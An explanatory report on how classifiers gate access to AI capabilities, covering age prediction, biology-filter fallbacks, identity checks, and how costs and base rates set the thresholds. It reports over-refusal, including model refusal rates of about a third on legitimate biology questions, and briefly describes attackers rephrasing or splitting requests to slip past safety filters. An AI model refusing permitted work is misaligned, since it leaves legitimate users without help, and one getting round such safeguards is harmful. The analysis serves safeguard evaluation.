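# Who bears the cost when classifiers gate access to AI capabilities

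## What does it mean for a classifier to gate access to an AI system?

Companies that sell access to AI models give different users different levels of access. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, puts accounts that appear to belong to teenagers into a restricted version of the product. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, diverts many biology questions to a weaker model. Both companies reserve their more permissive models for vetted customers. Software makes most of these decisions because no staff could review every account and message. In this report, a gate is any automated or partly automated check that determines whether a person or a request gets a given AI capability.

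Gates block some people who are entitled to access and let through some of the people or requests they are meant to stop. These two errors usually affect different people, so a single accuracy figure hides most of what matters about a gate.

### Scores and thresholds

A classifier is a program that sorts its inputs into categories. A spam filter, for example, assigns each email to the inbox or the junk folder. Most classifiers first compute a numerical score for how closely the input resembles the examples of one category that their developers trained them on. They then compare the score with a threshold, above which the operator has decided to impose a restriction. The operator can change this threshold without retraining the classifier, so a company could stop twice as many people just by lowering it.

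Suppose a company runs an age classifier over 1,000 accounts, of which 100 belong to minors and 900 to adults. The classifier gives each account a score between 0 and 1, and the company restricts every account that scores above 0.5. With invented but not outlandish numbers, the result might look like this:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minors | 80 (correct flags) | 20 (misses) | 100 |
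| Adults | 45 (wrongful blocks) | 855 (correctly left alone) | 900 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

A wrongful block is a false positive, in which the gate refuses, restricts or diverts a legitimate person or request. A miss is a false negative, in which a person or request that the gate was meant to stop gets through. In the table, the miss rate is 20 out of 100 minors, or 20%, and the wrongful-block rate is 45 out of 900 adults, or 5%. Adults also make up 45 of the 125 flagged accounts, or 36%, but that share depends heavily on how many minors there were to begin with. The company could therefore correctly say that its gate leaves 95% of adults alone, while a critic could correctly say that more than a third of the restricted users are adults.

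### The word "positive"

"Positive" here always means flagged, but research on identity matching often uses the word the other way round. In face recognition, a positive is a match between two photographs. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, a study for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describe how the software turns each face into a list of numbers, computes a similarity score for the pair and compares it with a threshold. When the software checks a person against one claimed identity, as a phone does, a false positive lets an impostor in and a false negative locks out the owner. When it searches for a face in a database, for instance of people whom a country has deported, a match counts against the person, so a false positive flags an innocent traveller.

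Age estimation follows the first pattern. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024) counts it as a false positive when someone under the legal age looks old enough to the software, which is a miss in the terms used here. NIST still applied that definition in April 2026, in its report card on an algorithm from the Irish firm Daon. A vendor that advertises a low false positive rate may therefore mean that few children get past, and the buyer may still not know how many adults get stopped. The 2024 report also uses two plainer words, "ineffectiveness" for how often under-age people pass and "inconvenience" for how often the system challenges people who are old enough.

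### The three gates

An age gate tries to work out whether a user is a minor. OpenAI began rolling one out across ChatGPT's consumer plans in January 2026. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), the model uses the account's age, the times of day it is active, patterns of use over time and the user's stated age. OpenAI's help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, also lists the general topics a person talks about. The model scores an account to judge the person behind it. OpenAI repeats this process and the prediction can change, so an adult who has had the full product for months may be moved to the teenage version. The adult can then send a live selfie or a government ID to Persona, an outside verification company. If Persona confirms that the user is an adult, OpenAI lifts the restrictions and stops predicting that account's age.

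Other age gates estimate age from the face. Hanaoka and colleagues explain that operators commonly set a "challenge age" well above the legal one, so that where the legal age is 18, anyone who looks younger than 25 has to offer some other proof. The buffer exists because the estimates are noisy. But even a perfectly accurate estimator would stop every customer aged 18 to 24 under this rule, so some of the wrongful blocks come from the rule itself, and better software would not remove them.

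A biosecurity filter classifies the text of each request separately and is meant to keep a model from helping someone build a biological weapon. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes the filter on Claude Fable 5, the company's general-access model at the time. Smaller AI systems run alongside the model and detect when a user asks for a safeguarded biology task or when the model produces a harmful output. If one of them fires, the request goes to Claude Opus 5, which has less biological ability, in what is called a fallback. At launch, the filter caught almost all biology queries, including harmless ones. Anthropic narrowed it in August 2026, but it still stops some requests that are very likely benign, as a safety margin like the challenge age of 25.

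Much of biology is dual-use, meaning useful for both beneficial and harmful ends, so no one can tell from a request alone which end is intended. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure. To develop it, scientists isolated toxic components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model for this reason. Anthropic's definition of a false positive differs from the definition of a wrongful block given above. Anthropic counts a false positive when the filter fires on content outside its intended scope, and dual-use research is inside that scope. If a vaccine researcher loses the stronger model's help, the flag therefore counts as correct, although she is a legitimate user with a legitimate request. A full measure of the filter's burden on legitimate users has to include cases like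 hers.

An identity check assesses the applicant, based on documents, an employer, an institution and sometimes a stated purpose. It typically happens once, before access is granted, and covers everything the applicant does afterwards. The case for it is easiest to see in computer security. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) points out that "find vulnerabilities in my code" could come from somebody patching software or from somebody preparing to break into it. A filter on the text can do little to tell them apart, so OpenAI gives more capability to people and teams it has reason to trust. A trusted access programme is an arrangement like this, in which vetted users get a model with fewer restrictions.

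Access programs differ in what applicants must show. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* takes applications from institutions that already have a service agreement with the company, and OpenAI reviews their governance, biosafety and security controls. Anthropic looks at a person's role when it offers laboratories a plan with usage credits. The applicant must be a principal investigator (the scientist who heads a research group) or equivalent at an academic or nonprofit institution, and can then add the rest of the lab, so one decision can determine access for a dozen people who never applied.

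A restricted model may be the same one the public already uses. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as the same model with different levels of safeguards, the first on general sale and the second available only to members of trusted access programmes. As of Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, security teams and life scientists apply through two separate verification programmes. An error at one gate exposes a person to the errors of the next. A biologist whom the filter keeps stopping ends up applying through the identity check, and an adult whom the age gate mistakes for a teenager ends up at Persona's camera check.

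### What follows a flag

The consequences run, roughly from mild to severe:

- A teen mode. The account stays open and most of the product still works, but OpenAI reduces content such as graphic violence, romantic or sexual roleplay and material that promotes unhealthy dieting.
- A fallback. The user gets an answer, from a model that is worse at the task.
- A refusal. The user gets no answer to that request, though the next one may go through.
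- A demand for identification. The user has to hand over a selfie or a government document, in some cases by a deadline. People without suitable papers may have no way to comply.
- An account ban. The user loses the whole service, including work that had nothing to do with the flag.

The order is only rough, because a teen mode that an adult never notices, and so never contests, could harm that adult more over a year than one refusal.

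The harm a classifier's errors cause depends on what happens after a request is flagged. If a filter wrongly flags 1% of legitimate requests and the errors are independent, a student who sends 50 legitimate requests in a day has a 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40%, chance of being flagged at least once. If a flag only triggers a fallback, she gets a weaker answer to that request and may not care. If the company closes accounts on the first flag, the same classifier at the same threshold would lock out about 40% of such students by the end of the day. In practice, errors cluster on people whose ordinary work resembles what the filter is meant to catch, so a virologist may be flagged all day while an accountant is never flagged.

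The severity of the consequence also affects how much a correct flag hinders an attacker. Someone who gets a refusal or a fallback can rephrase and try again right away, whereas a ban at least forces him to open a new account. Companies therefore can't solve the problem by choosing the gentlest consequence everywhere.

### Moving the threshold and improving the classifier

Go back to the table of 1,000 accounts. If the company lowers its cut-off from 0.5 to 0.3, the gate might catch 92 of the 100 minors but stop 130 adults instead of 45. If it raises the cut-off to 0.7, it might stop only 15 adults and miss 40 minors. No setting of the threshold improves both numbers, because a minor and an adult with the same score always get the same treatment. (The direction differs between systems. A higher threshold makes this gate more lenient, whereas it makes a face matcher stricter, since there a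 high score is what gets a person in. "Stricter" and "looser" are safer words than "higher" and "lower".)

Catching more of the people a classifier is meant to block can mean wrongly blocking many others. When NIST tested software for estimating age from faces in 2014, a 17-year-old had a 29% chance of passing for 21 with the most accurate algorithm. An operator who wanted to detect 98% of under-age people would have wrongly flagged 39% of those over 21.

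A better classifier can benefit both groups. If the software separates the scores of minors and adults more clearly, the company might catch 92 minors while stopping only 25 adults. Algorithms that estimate age from faces have improved in a similar way. Hanaoka and colleagues found that the best algorithm's average error on a common set of visa photographs fell from 4.3 years in 2014 to 3.1 a decade later.

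Outsiders often find it hard to tell whether a company has improved its classifier or only loosened the threshold. Anthropic's August 2026 update cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its own tests, which a looser threshold alone could have achieved. But Anthropic also rewrote the rules that define the filter's scope, retrained the filter on new data and checked that it still generally fired on harmful and dual-use content, which suggests real improvement. The size of that improvement depends on how often the filter misses such content, which "generally" does not specify.

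Better software can also improve a classifier only so far. If a vaccine researcher and a weapon builder type the same words, a classifier given only those words must give both the same score, however good it becomes. Telling them apart requires other information, such as who is asking, but collecting that information reduces privacy and relying on it introduces new errors.

### Three decisions

Someone has to decide where to set the threshold. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), the US government's standard for checking identities online, publishes error limits for software that compares an applicant's face with a claimed identity. The software may wrongly accept at most 1 in 10,000 impostor comparisons and wrongly reject at most 1 in 100 genuine ones. The permitted rate of wrongful rejections is a hundred times that of wrongful acceptances, but a vendor cannot meet one limit by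 ignoring the other. Whether this ratio is right depends on how much harm each error does.

A second decision is who bears the burden of proof, and therefore loses when the evidence is inconclusive. OpenAI says that when it is not confident about someone's age or has incomplete information, its age gate defaults to the safer experience. An adult whose age is in doubt is therefore treated as a teenager until she proves otherwise. A company could use the same classifier but bear the burden of proof itself.

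The third is appeal, meaning what a person can do after being flagged, how long it takes and who reviews the case. An adult whom ChatGPT mistakes for a minor can submit a selfie or an ID. A biologist whom Anthropic's filter repeatedly flags can apply for verification, which may change how the company treats her later requests but doesn't help with the one it has just diverted.

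## How do the costs of the two errors set the threshold?

The operator of a gate can at best estimate the probability that a request is harmful. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) sets out the standard rule for turning that probability into a decision, which is to take the action with the lower expected cost.

### Deriving the rule

Let p be the probability that a request is harmful, C_block the cost of one wrongful block, and C_miss the cost of one miss. We assume for now that correct decisions cost nothing.

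- If the gate blocks the request, it does damage only when the request was legitimate. The expected cost is (1 − p) × C_block.
- If the gate allows the request, it does damage only when the request was harmful. The expected cost is p × C_miss.

Blocking is cheaper when (1 − p) × C_block < p × C_miss. Collecting the terms in p gives the rule:

p > C_block / (C_block + C_miss)

The threshold depends only on R, the harm of one miss divided by the harm of one wrongful block. The gate should block whenever p exceeds 1 / (1 + R). If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. It falls to 10% if a miss is nine times as bad, and to 1% if a miss is 99 times as bad. At a 1% threshold, 99 of every 100 people stopped right at the threshold are innocent, even when the gate works as intended.

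Elkan gives the example of a bank that refuses a large credit card purchase even though it is probably genuine. Refusing a genuine purchase annoys the customer and costs the bank $20, while refusing a fraudulent one gains it $20. Approving a genuine purchase earns the bank 2% of the price, while approving a fraudulent one loses the whole price. With these figures, the bank should refuse a $100 purchase once the chance of fraud passes about 15%, but a $5,000 purchase once it passes about 2%. A biosecurity filter could likewise use a lower threshold for questions about making a virus more transmissible than for questions about pond algae.

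Each cost is strictly the difference between getting the decision wrong and getting it right, so C_miss covers only the harm that a block would have prevented. If a would-be attacker can get the same answer from another company's model, a miss adds very little harm. Elkan also warns against measuring costs from inconsistent baselines. An operator who counts a researcher's lost answer as a cost of blocking and again as a benefit of allowing mistakenly doubles C_block.

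### Base rates and the marginal case

A classifier's score is often not a usable probability. Suppose a developer trains a filter on equal numbers of dangerous and harmless requests, and the filter gives a request a score of 0.99. In the training data, that meant odds of 99 to 1 that the request was dangerous. If only one real request in a million is dangerous, the odds have to be scaled down by a factor of about a million, and the true probability is about 1 in 10,100. Elkan proves the general version of this correction, which assumes that the mix of dangerous and harmless requests has changed but each kind still looks the way it did in training.

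The rule can therefore also use the base rate, b, which is the share of all requests that are harmful. The other ingredient is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common a given score is among harmful requests than among legitimate ones. The best threshold is the score at which

likelihood ratio = (1 − b) / b × C_block / C_miss

Medical researchers use the same formula. *Deciding on Interferon-Free Treatment for Chronic Hepatitis C* uses it to calculate how stiff a patient's liver must be before treatment is worthwhile.

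The likelihood ratio in the formula is the ratio for a case exactly at the threshold, which can be much lower than the average for everyone above it. *The likelihood ratio and its graphical representation* (Habibzadeh and Habibzadeh, 2019) gives a made-up example of a blood sugar test for diabetes with a cut-off of 98. A reading of exactly 98 is 2.68 times as common among diabetics as among healthy people, whereas a reading of 98 or more is 12 times as common. If one person in ten has diabetes, 57% of those who test positive have it, but whether to move the cut-off depends on the percentage among those who score exactly 98, which is only about 23%.

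The same reasoning applies to the invented age gate from the previous section, with 100 minors and 900 adults. Lowering its cut-off from 0.7 to 0.5 catches 20 more minors and restricts 30 more adults, or 1.5 adults per extra minor. Lowering it again to 0.3 catches another 12 minors and restricts another 85 adults, or about 7 per extra minor. So 0.5 is the best of the three settings if missing a minor is between 1.5 and about 7 times as bad as restricting an adult. The totals at 0.3 (92 minors caught and 130 adults restricted) look favorable because they combine the last 12 minors with earlier ones who were caught at a much lower ratio of restricted adults.

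### A rare catastrophe and a common harm

A hypothetical biosecurity filter screens 100 million requests, of which one in a million is dangerous. It catches 99% of the dangerous requests and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest. That gives 99 catches, one miss and about one million wrongful blocks. The filter does more good than harm only if each catch prevents at least 10,100 times as much harm as a wrongful block causes.

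That figure is an average, and the marginal one can be much worse. Suppose a looser setting of the same filter would catch 95% and wrongly block 0.1%. That would mean 95 catches and about 100,000 wrongful blocks, or roughly 1,050 per catch. Tightening the filter to the original setting would add four catches and 900,000 wrongful blocks, or 225,000 per additional catch. Someone who would accept up to 50,000 wrongful blocks per catch should want the filter, but at the looser setting.

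The second example is an age gate on a service where about one user in nine is a minor. ChatGPT's proportion was close to that in early 2026. eWeek's *ChatGPT Nears 1 Billion Weekly Users in Record Growth Surge* (2026) put its total at around 900 million users a week, and Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*, which relays reporting by the Wall Street Journal, put the number of teenagers at around 100 million. With nine million users, one million of them minors, a gate with the same error rates as the biosecurity filter would catch 990,000 minors and wrongly restrict 80,000 adults, a ratio of about 12 to 1.

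Even a much worse age gate could pass the test. According to Engadget, OpenAI's system at one point misclassified 12% of minors as adults. If a gate misses that many minors and restricts 5% of adults (an assumed figure), it catches 880,000 minors and restricts 400,000 adults. Such a gate is worth using even if restricting an adult is twice as bad as missing a minor.

Applying the formula to several cost ratios, all of them invented, gives these thresholds:

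| Gate | Base rate | Cost ratio | Block above a probability of | Likelihood ratio at the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity filter | 1 in 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| Biosecurity filter | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |
| Age gate | 1 in 9 | 2 | 33% | 4 |
| Age gate | 1 in 9 | 8 | 11% | 1 |

Because a catastrophe would do so much harm, the probability threshold in the first row is only 1 in 10,000. But catastrophic requests are so rare that reaching even this threshold takes strong evidence: a request has to look 100 times more typical of dangerous users than of innocent ones. The age gate can act on much weaker evidence, and a third of the people at its threshold are minors. A likelihood ratio of 1 means blocking anything that looks even slightly more suspicious than average, so in the second and fourth rows a large share of ordinary users would lose access.

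### Youden's J

Many developers choose thresholds without mentioning costs. A popular method is to maximise Youden's J, which is the catch rate minus the wrongful-block rate. A gate that stops everyone or no one scores 0, and a perfect gate scores 1.

J is not neutral between the two errors, even though it gives the two rates equal weight, because the rates have different denominators. In the group of 100 minors and 900 adults, catching one more minor raises the catch rate by 1/100, while restricting one more adult raises the wrongful-block rate by only 1/900. Using J therefore means treating one missed minor as exactly as bad as nine restricted adults. Smits (2010) proves in *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio* that using J implies a cost ratio of (1 − b) / b, where b is the share of cases that are harmful. The ratio is 1 when half the cases are harmful, 8 when one in nine is, and 999,999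 when one in a million is.

This can change the decision. For the invented age gate, J is 58 points at a cut-off of 0.7, 75 at 0.5 and 78 at 0.3, so maximizing J means choosing 0.3. But an operator who thinks a miss is five times as bad as a wrongful block should prefer 0.5.

Smits accepts J for some uses. Where few people are ill and a positive result only sends someone to a doctor, a health service may want a test that misses almost no one who is ill, and choosing by J gives such a test. By the same reasoning, J might suit a gate whose only consequence is a quick second check, but it would be a poor way to decide on account bans.

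*Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026), a study of the filters that screen language models, selects its "optimal" threshold by J on 100 harmful and 100 harmless records from a hate speech dataset. On that balanced test set, the two errors count equally. If a company used the same threshold on traffic in which one message in 1,000 was harmful, the choice would be right only if a miss were 999 times as bad as a wrongful block. The study also gives a "pessimistic" threshold, based on the lowest score of any known harmful record. Choosing it implies that no number of wrongful blocks could justify missing a harmful example of a kind already known.

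### Objections to the rule

Nobody can put a credible figure on the cost of a biological catastrophe, but Smits argues, writing about medical tests, that a rough judgment of which error matters more is enough to set a threshold. Any threshold is also optimal for some cost ratio, whether or not anyone chose that ratio, so an operator can work backwards from the threshold to the ratio. Suppose each wrongful block in the hypothetical biosecurity filter costs a user $1 in lost time. Blocking a dangerous request must then be worth about $10,100 for the filter to break even. If a pandemic costs $1 trillion, this means a typical dangerous request must raise the chance of one by about one in a hundred million. People can at least debate that figure. Still, Smits's argument is weaker here than in medicine. If reasonable estimates of the cost ratio run from 10,000 to 10 million, the likelihood ratio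 at the threshold runs from 100 down to 0.1, so the filter could stop anything from only very suspicious requests to many that look safer than average.

A precautionary critic would go further and argue that if the harm is large enough, even a tiny probability of it justifies a block. With a cost ratio of one billion and a base rate of one in a million, the filter should let a request through only if it looks at least a thousand times more typical of innocent users than of dangerous ones. With a still larger ratio, the filter should block everything, in which case no threshold will help and the company shouldn't offer the model at all.

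But the argument also applies to blocks. Some of the wrongly blocked requests come from people who work on vaccines or on detecting outbreaks, and each of those blocks carries a tiny probability of a huge harm. If remote catastrophes count towards C_miss, they must also count towards C_block, and the ratio between the two may then be far less extreme than the size of a pandemic suggests. The ratio could still be extreme. If someone has examined both sides and still thinks misses are a billion times worse, the formula will rightly give them a very strict filter. If someone treats catastrophe as infinitely bad, the formula will give them no answer, because both costs are then infinite.

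The rule also treats the miss rate as fixed, although attackers adapt to a filter. They rephrase requests, split them up or present them as homework, so harmful requests no longer look the way they did in training. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Innocent users mostly don't adapt, so the wrongful blocks remain while the catches fall. If attackers' efforts cut the hypothetical filter's catches from 99 to 50, the number of wrongful blocks per catch would rise from 10,100 to 20,000.

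The formula still holds in that case, but the operator has to use the miss rate against people who are trying to get past the filter. Even without an attacker, a miss rate measured on one set of prompts may not carry over to another. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) found that a filter called Jev gave much higher harmfulness scores to the prompts in one standard collection than to the unsafe prompts in another. A threshold that works very well on the first collection may therefore miss more of the unsafe prompts in the second.

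The objection I find hardest to answer within the formula is about whose costs it adds up.

Elkan measures costs and benefits to the decision-maker, which in the credit card example is the bank. A company that applied the rule this way would count a lost subscription but not a customer's delayed experiment or the harm to most victims of a pandemic. It could correct this by counting everyone's costs, but a sum doesn't reflect how those costs are distributed. A million wrongful blocks spread over a million people come to the same total as a thousand blocks for each of a thousand virologists, even if the virologists can no longer do their jobs. Weighting repeated blocks more heavily would help, as would a separate limit on the costs any one group bears.

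### Setting a budget for wrongful blocks

A legitimate-access budget limits the share of legitimate requests that the gate may interfere with. The operator sets this limit first, then picks the strictest threshold that stays within it, without having to estimate how much harm a catastrophe would cause. The threshold still implies some ratio between the costs of the two errors, but the operator has made a promise that people harmed by wrongful blocks can check.

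Fixing the share of harmless requests that may be refused also makes safeguards easier to compare. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* held this share equal when it compared a simple input filter with a more complex system that also reviewed some of the model's answers. The extra review brought only a small benefit, which was not consistent on fresh data.

An operator could instead set a limit on misses. *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* (2026) treats a miss as the critical failure and uses the false omission rate, the share of allowed requests that are harmful. This measure can mislead when harms are rare. In the hypothetical biology traffic, only one allowed request in a million would be harmful with no filter, so the operator could switch the filter off and still meet a cap of one in 100,000.

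### Mahato's test of a 20% budget

*Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (Mahato, 2026), first posted in July and later extended, applied a legitimate-access budget to biology assistants. The first experiment used 181 biology questions that a public dataset labels as legitimate. Four models answered them: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash and OpenAI's o4-mini. Mahato then passed the answers through six filters, ranging from simple word-matching rules to other language models acting as moderators.

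The limit was that users should receive a warning, an edited answer or a refusal on at most 20% of legitimate questions. For each filter, Mahato tried 22 thresholds on 90 of these questions and counted how often this would have happened. Mahato then computed an upper confidence bound from each count, a figure that the true rate is very unlikely to exceed, and chose the smallest, and therefore strictest, threshold whose bound was at most 20%. Mahato used the other 91 questions as a check.

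The confidence bound makes the rule much stricter than "20%" sounds. Mahato compared 24 combinations of model and filter at 22 thresholds each and allowed a 5% chance of error across all of them together, so each bound had to be very cautious. With 90 questions, a filter that interferes with none still gets a bound of 9.8%, and one that interferes with just five fails.

Neither Claude model could meet the budget with any filter at any threshold, because a filter can't restore an answer that the provider has already withheld. Claude Opus 4.8 refused 33.1% of the legitimate questions and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 32.0% before Mahato's filters were applied. Gemini 3.5 Flash and o4-mini refused none.

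Several filters met the budget for wrongful blocks on the two rival models, but meeting the budget doesn't ensure that a filter catches anything. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as the moderator, the system interfered with 3.3% of the held-out legitimate questions on Gemini. It intervened on dual-use prompts 59.6 percentage points more often than on matched harmless prompts from RefusalBench, a test of biology refusals. An off-the-shelf toxicity classifier from IBM also met the budget, but it didn't distinguish the dual-use prompts from the harmless ones at all.

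The selected threshold could also change when the filter and the answers stayed the same. On o4-mini, the Claude moderator's threshold was 0.35 when Mahato's statistical correction covered 16 combinations of model and filter, and 0.75 when it covered 24. Its advantage on dual-use prompts fell from 57.4 points to 27.7.

In August 2026 Mahato ran a second experiment with Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, this time calibrating the budget on ordinary biology research questions from the LAB-Bench benchmark. Two of six configurations passed, both on Opus 4.5. But the provider by itself had refused all 47 dual-use prompts and 21 of the 47 matched harmless ones, which gives a Youden's J of 55.3 points. One filter left J unchanged and the other lowered it by 4.3 points. Both configurations looked selective when measured by J, even though nearly half of the harmless prompts in the matched set went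 unanswered.

Mahato then fixed those two configurations and tried them on 104 new pairs of harmless and risky questions, and both failed. One interfered with 42 of the 104 harmless questions (40.4%, with an upper bound of 51.8%) and the other with 31 (29.8%, with an upper bound of 40.9%). On the held-out LAB-Bench questions, the same configurations had interfered with only 3.7% and 0%. The guarantee behind the budget covers only questions drawn from the same population as the calibration set, and the harmless questions in the new pairs came from a different population. The provider's refusals alone accounted for 31 of the blocked harmless questions.

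These figures come from benchmark tasks, and nobody knows how closely such tasks resemble what biologists ask. A model expanded 30 handwritten questions into the 104 new pairs, so the pairs are not independent tests, and no independent experts had confirmed their labels. Mahato counted interventions and did not measure biological risk. None of the other models tried as judges could tell accurately enough whether the filters had removed dangerous content. The results don't carry over to the filters companies run in their own products.

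Mahato concludes that an evaluation should cover the whole path from question to answer, including the provider's own refusals. The choice of calibration questions matters just as much, because a company that calibrates on everyday biology could truthfully report staying within a 20% budget while blocking four in ten questions from researchers whose harmless work resembles dangerous work.

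## What do age gates get wrong, and whom does each error hurt?

Nobody outside OpenAI can yet compare the two errors of ChatGPT's age gate. Press reports give a rate at which it mistakes minors for adults. There are many complaints about it mistaking adults for minors, but no published rate. More is known about software that estimates age from a face, because NIST tests it and publishes both error rates. ChatGPT users may also encounter that kind of software when they try to correct the gate's mistake.

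### How an adult ends up in the teenage version

OpenAI automatically puts ChatGPT users who give their age as 13 to 17 into the teenage version. For everyone else, it relies on the prediction model described earlier, which uses only indirect clues. A night-shift nurse may be online at the same hours as a teenager who can't sleep, and a chemistry teacher asks about the same homework as her pupils. OpenAI may move an account to the teenage version even if it lists an adult date of birth, since a teenager could have entered a false one.

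The teenage version has become more restrictive. In January 2026, it mainly reduced content such as violence, sexual roleplay, depictions of self-harm and risky viral challenges. In August, OpenAI launched a fuller product called ChatGPT for Teens, in which the model should also avoid romantic language, not encourage emotional dependence and never imply that it has feelings. Constantin's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) quotes the company's head of youth and families as saying that the model also shouldn't call itself a friend. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) says the product can detect when a user seems to be taking a shortcut on homework and steer them to Study Mode, which asks guiding questions instead of giving the solution. This may be good for a 15-year-old, but a 40-year-old engineer who is mistaken for a teenager and wants an equation solved before a meeting would probably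 find ChatGPT less useful, and might not know why.

An adult placed in the wrong version can see their assigned age category in the account settings and then take the Persona check described earlier, which in some countries may require both a selfie and an ID. OpenAI receives either a date of birth or an age prediction from Persona, which suggests that Persona estimates age from the face when it has only a selfie. If so, an adult who looks young could also fail this check and need to provide an ID such as a passport.

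Some adults may not even be able to verify their age. OpenAI promises that adults can do so at any time if an updated prediction has moved them out of the adult version, but it tells others to check whether their account is eligible. The company has also acknowledged a temporary fault that showed the verification option in its mobile apps to people who couldn't use it.

### The adult mode that never launched

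OpenAI had planned to make much more depend on this gate. In October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT would produce erotica for verified adults from December. He called the change "just one example of us allowing more user freedom for adults" (Fortune, 2025). NYU Stern's *AI Chatbots' Coming Age-Verification Headache* cited the plan as a sign of how urgently chatbots needed age checks that work at scale.

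OpenAI's wellbeing advisory board unanimously opposed the plan at a briefing in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which relays reporting by the Wall Street Journal. The members argued that erotica could foster an unhealthy dependence on the chatbot and that minors would find ways around the gate. OpenAI postponed the launch in early March. Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026) reported that by 26 March the company had shelved the project indefinitely and wanted to study the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding anything. In September, Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported that the mode still had no launch date and that the usual limits on erotic content still applied.

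Shelving adult mode made both of the gate's errors less harmful. If it had launched, a 15-year-old mistaken for an adult could have had ChatGPT write erotica, and an adult mistaken for a minor would have lost access to it. Now the 15-year-old gets the ordinary ChatGPT, which has looser limits than the teenage version but still restricts erotica. A miss rate that is unacceptable for adult mode may therefore be tolerable without it. OpenAI seems to have thought so too. Axios' *AI distances itself from adult content that once drove the tech revolution* (2026) lists errors in age prediction among the reasons for dropping the erotica plan, but the company kept using the same kind of prediction to assign people to the teenage version.

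### What the 12% figure implies

The Wall Street Journal reported the previous section's 12% miss rate in March 2026 and said it applied "at times". At that rate, 12 million of the roughly 100 million weekly users under 18 would get the adult version each week.

That product is only a rough guide. "At times" implies that the rate varied, and OpenAI said in January that it was still refining the model. The estimate also depends on which minors the company tested. A teenager who gives her real age goes into the teenage version without any prediction, so the gate only needs to identify teenagers who claim to be adults. The model uses stated age as an input, so their false ages can mislead it. If OpenAI measured the 12% on minors in general, the miss rate among those who lie could well be higher. If it measured the 12% only on those who lie, then 12 million is too high, because the calculation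 also applies that rate to teenagers who gave their real age.

News outlets also describe the error differently. Keegan, in *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT's planned "adult mode" caused concern within OpenAI*, agrees with The Decoder that 12% refers to minors taken for adults. Axios mentions an error rate above 10% without saying which group is misclassified. The Next Web (2026) puts the rate at about 10% and interprets it as one user in ten who could be misclassified, which would be 90 million of the 900 million weekly users. If 12 million of them were minors, the other 78 million would be adults placed in the teenage version. The Journal's account is probably the better guide because it is more specific, but it gives no figure for wrongly restricted adults.

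With about 800 million adult users, each percentage point of wrongful blocks affects 8 million adults. If the gate wrongly flags more than 1.5% of adults, it restricts more adults than the number of minors it misses. Staying below that rate would be hard because the gate treats doubtful cases as minors.

The evidence on adults is anecdotal. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* described adult subscribers who had ended up in the teenage version in early 2026, and suggested that new accounts, late-night use and questions on teenage topics made this more likely. Android Authority's *ChatGPT is rolling out YouTube-style age prediction* (2026) said that a similar system that YouTube had introduced the year before had wrongly caught "countless" adult accounts. Complaints show that the error happens but not how often, partly because adults who don't notice the change don't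 complain.

OpenAI could count the flagged adults who prove their age through Persona, but that number would also be too low, because some adults will accept the teenage version and others will leave. One Reddit user quoted by TechRadar threatened to delete their account if OpenAI asked for a selfie. It would be better to draw a random sample of flagged and unflagged accounts and pay their owners to prove their age. OpenAI would then have both error rates at the threshold it uses.

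OpenAI gave neither rate in January or August. It has added tests for under-18s to its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models, but those tests measure how a model answers teenagers on subjects such as self-harm and eating disorders, not whether the gate recognizes a teenager.

### Why a face has to look 25 to pass as 18

Unlike ChatGPT's age prediction, facial age estimation works from a photograph. Developers train the software on photographs of people whose ages they know, and it then estimates a new person's age in years from their face. It can do this without identifying the person, and the operator can delete the photograph immediately afterwards.

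The estimates are often off by two or three years. In the August 2025 edition of NIST's test, by Hanaoka and colleagues, the most accurate software was off by an average of 2.2 years for people aged 18 to 24 in photographs from US immigration offices. The challenge age of 25 or more, described earlier, is a buffer against such errors.

The same edition shows what the buffer costs. Here are three of the algorithms, together with a hypothetical one that never makes a mistake:

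| | 17-year-olds who pass at 25 | 17-year-olds who pass at 28 | Adults challenged at 25 | Adults challenged at 28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regula | 2.4% | 0.5% | 12.6% | 19.0% |
| Yoti (latest of three entries) | 6.7% | 1.9% | 9.2% | 15.2% |
| Viante.AI | 37.3% | 9.5% | 3.6% | 10.5% |
| Perfect estimator | 0% | 0% | 13.0% | 18.5% |

NIST gives every age from 18 to 71 equal weight when it calculates the share of adults challenged. Ages 18 to 24 make up 7 of those 54 years, so a perfect estimator would challenge 13.0% of adults. Regula's software challenges almost the same share. Viante's challenges just 3.6%, but only because it tends to overestimate young people's ages, and more than a third of 17-year-olds get past it. A vendor could advertise the 3.6% figure to make a poor algorithm sound convenient.

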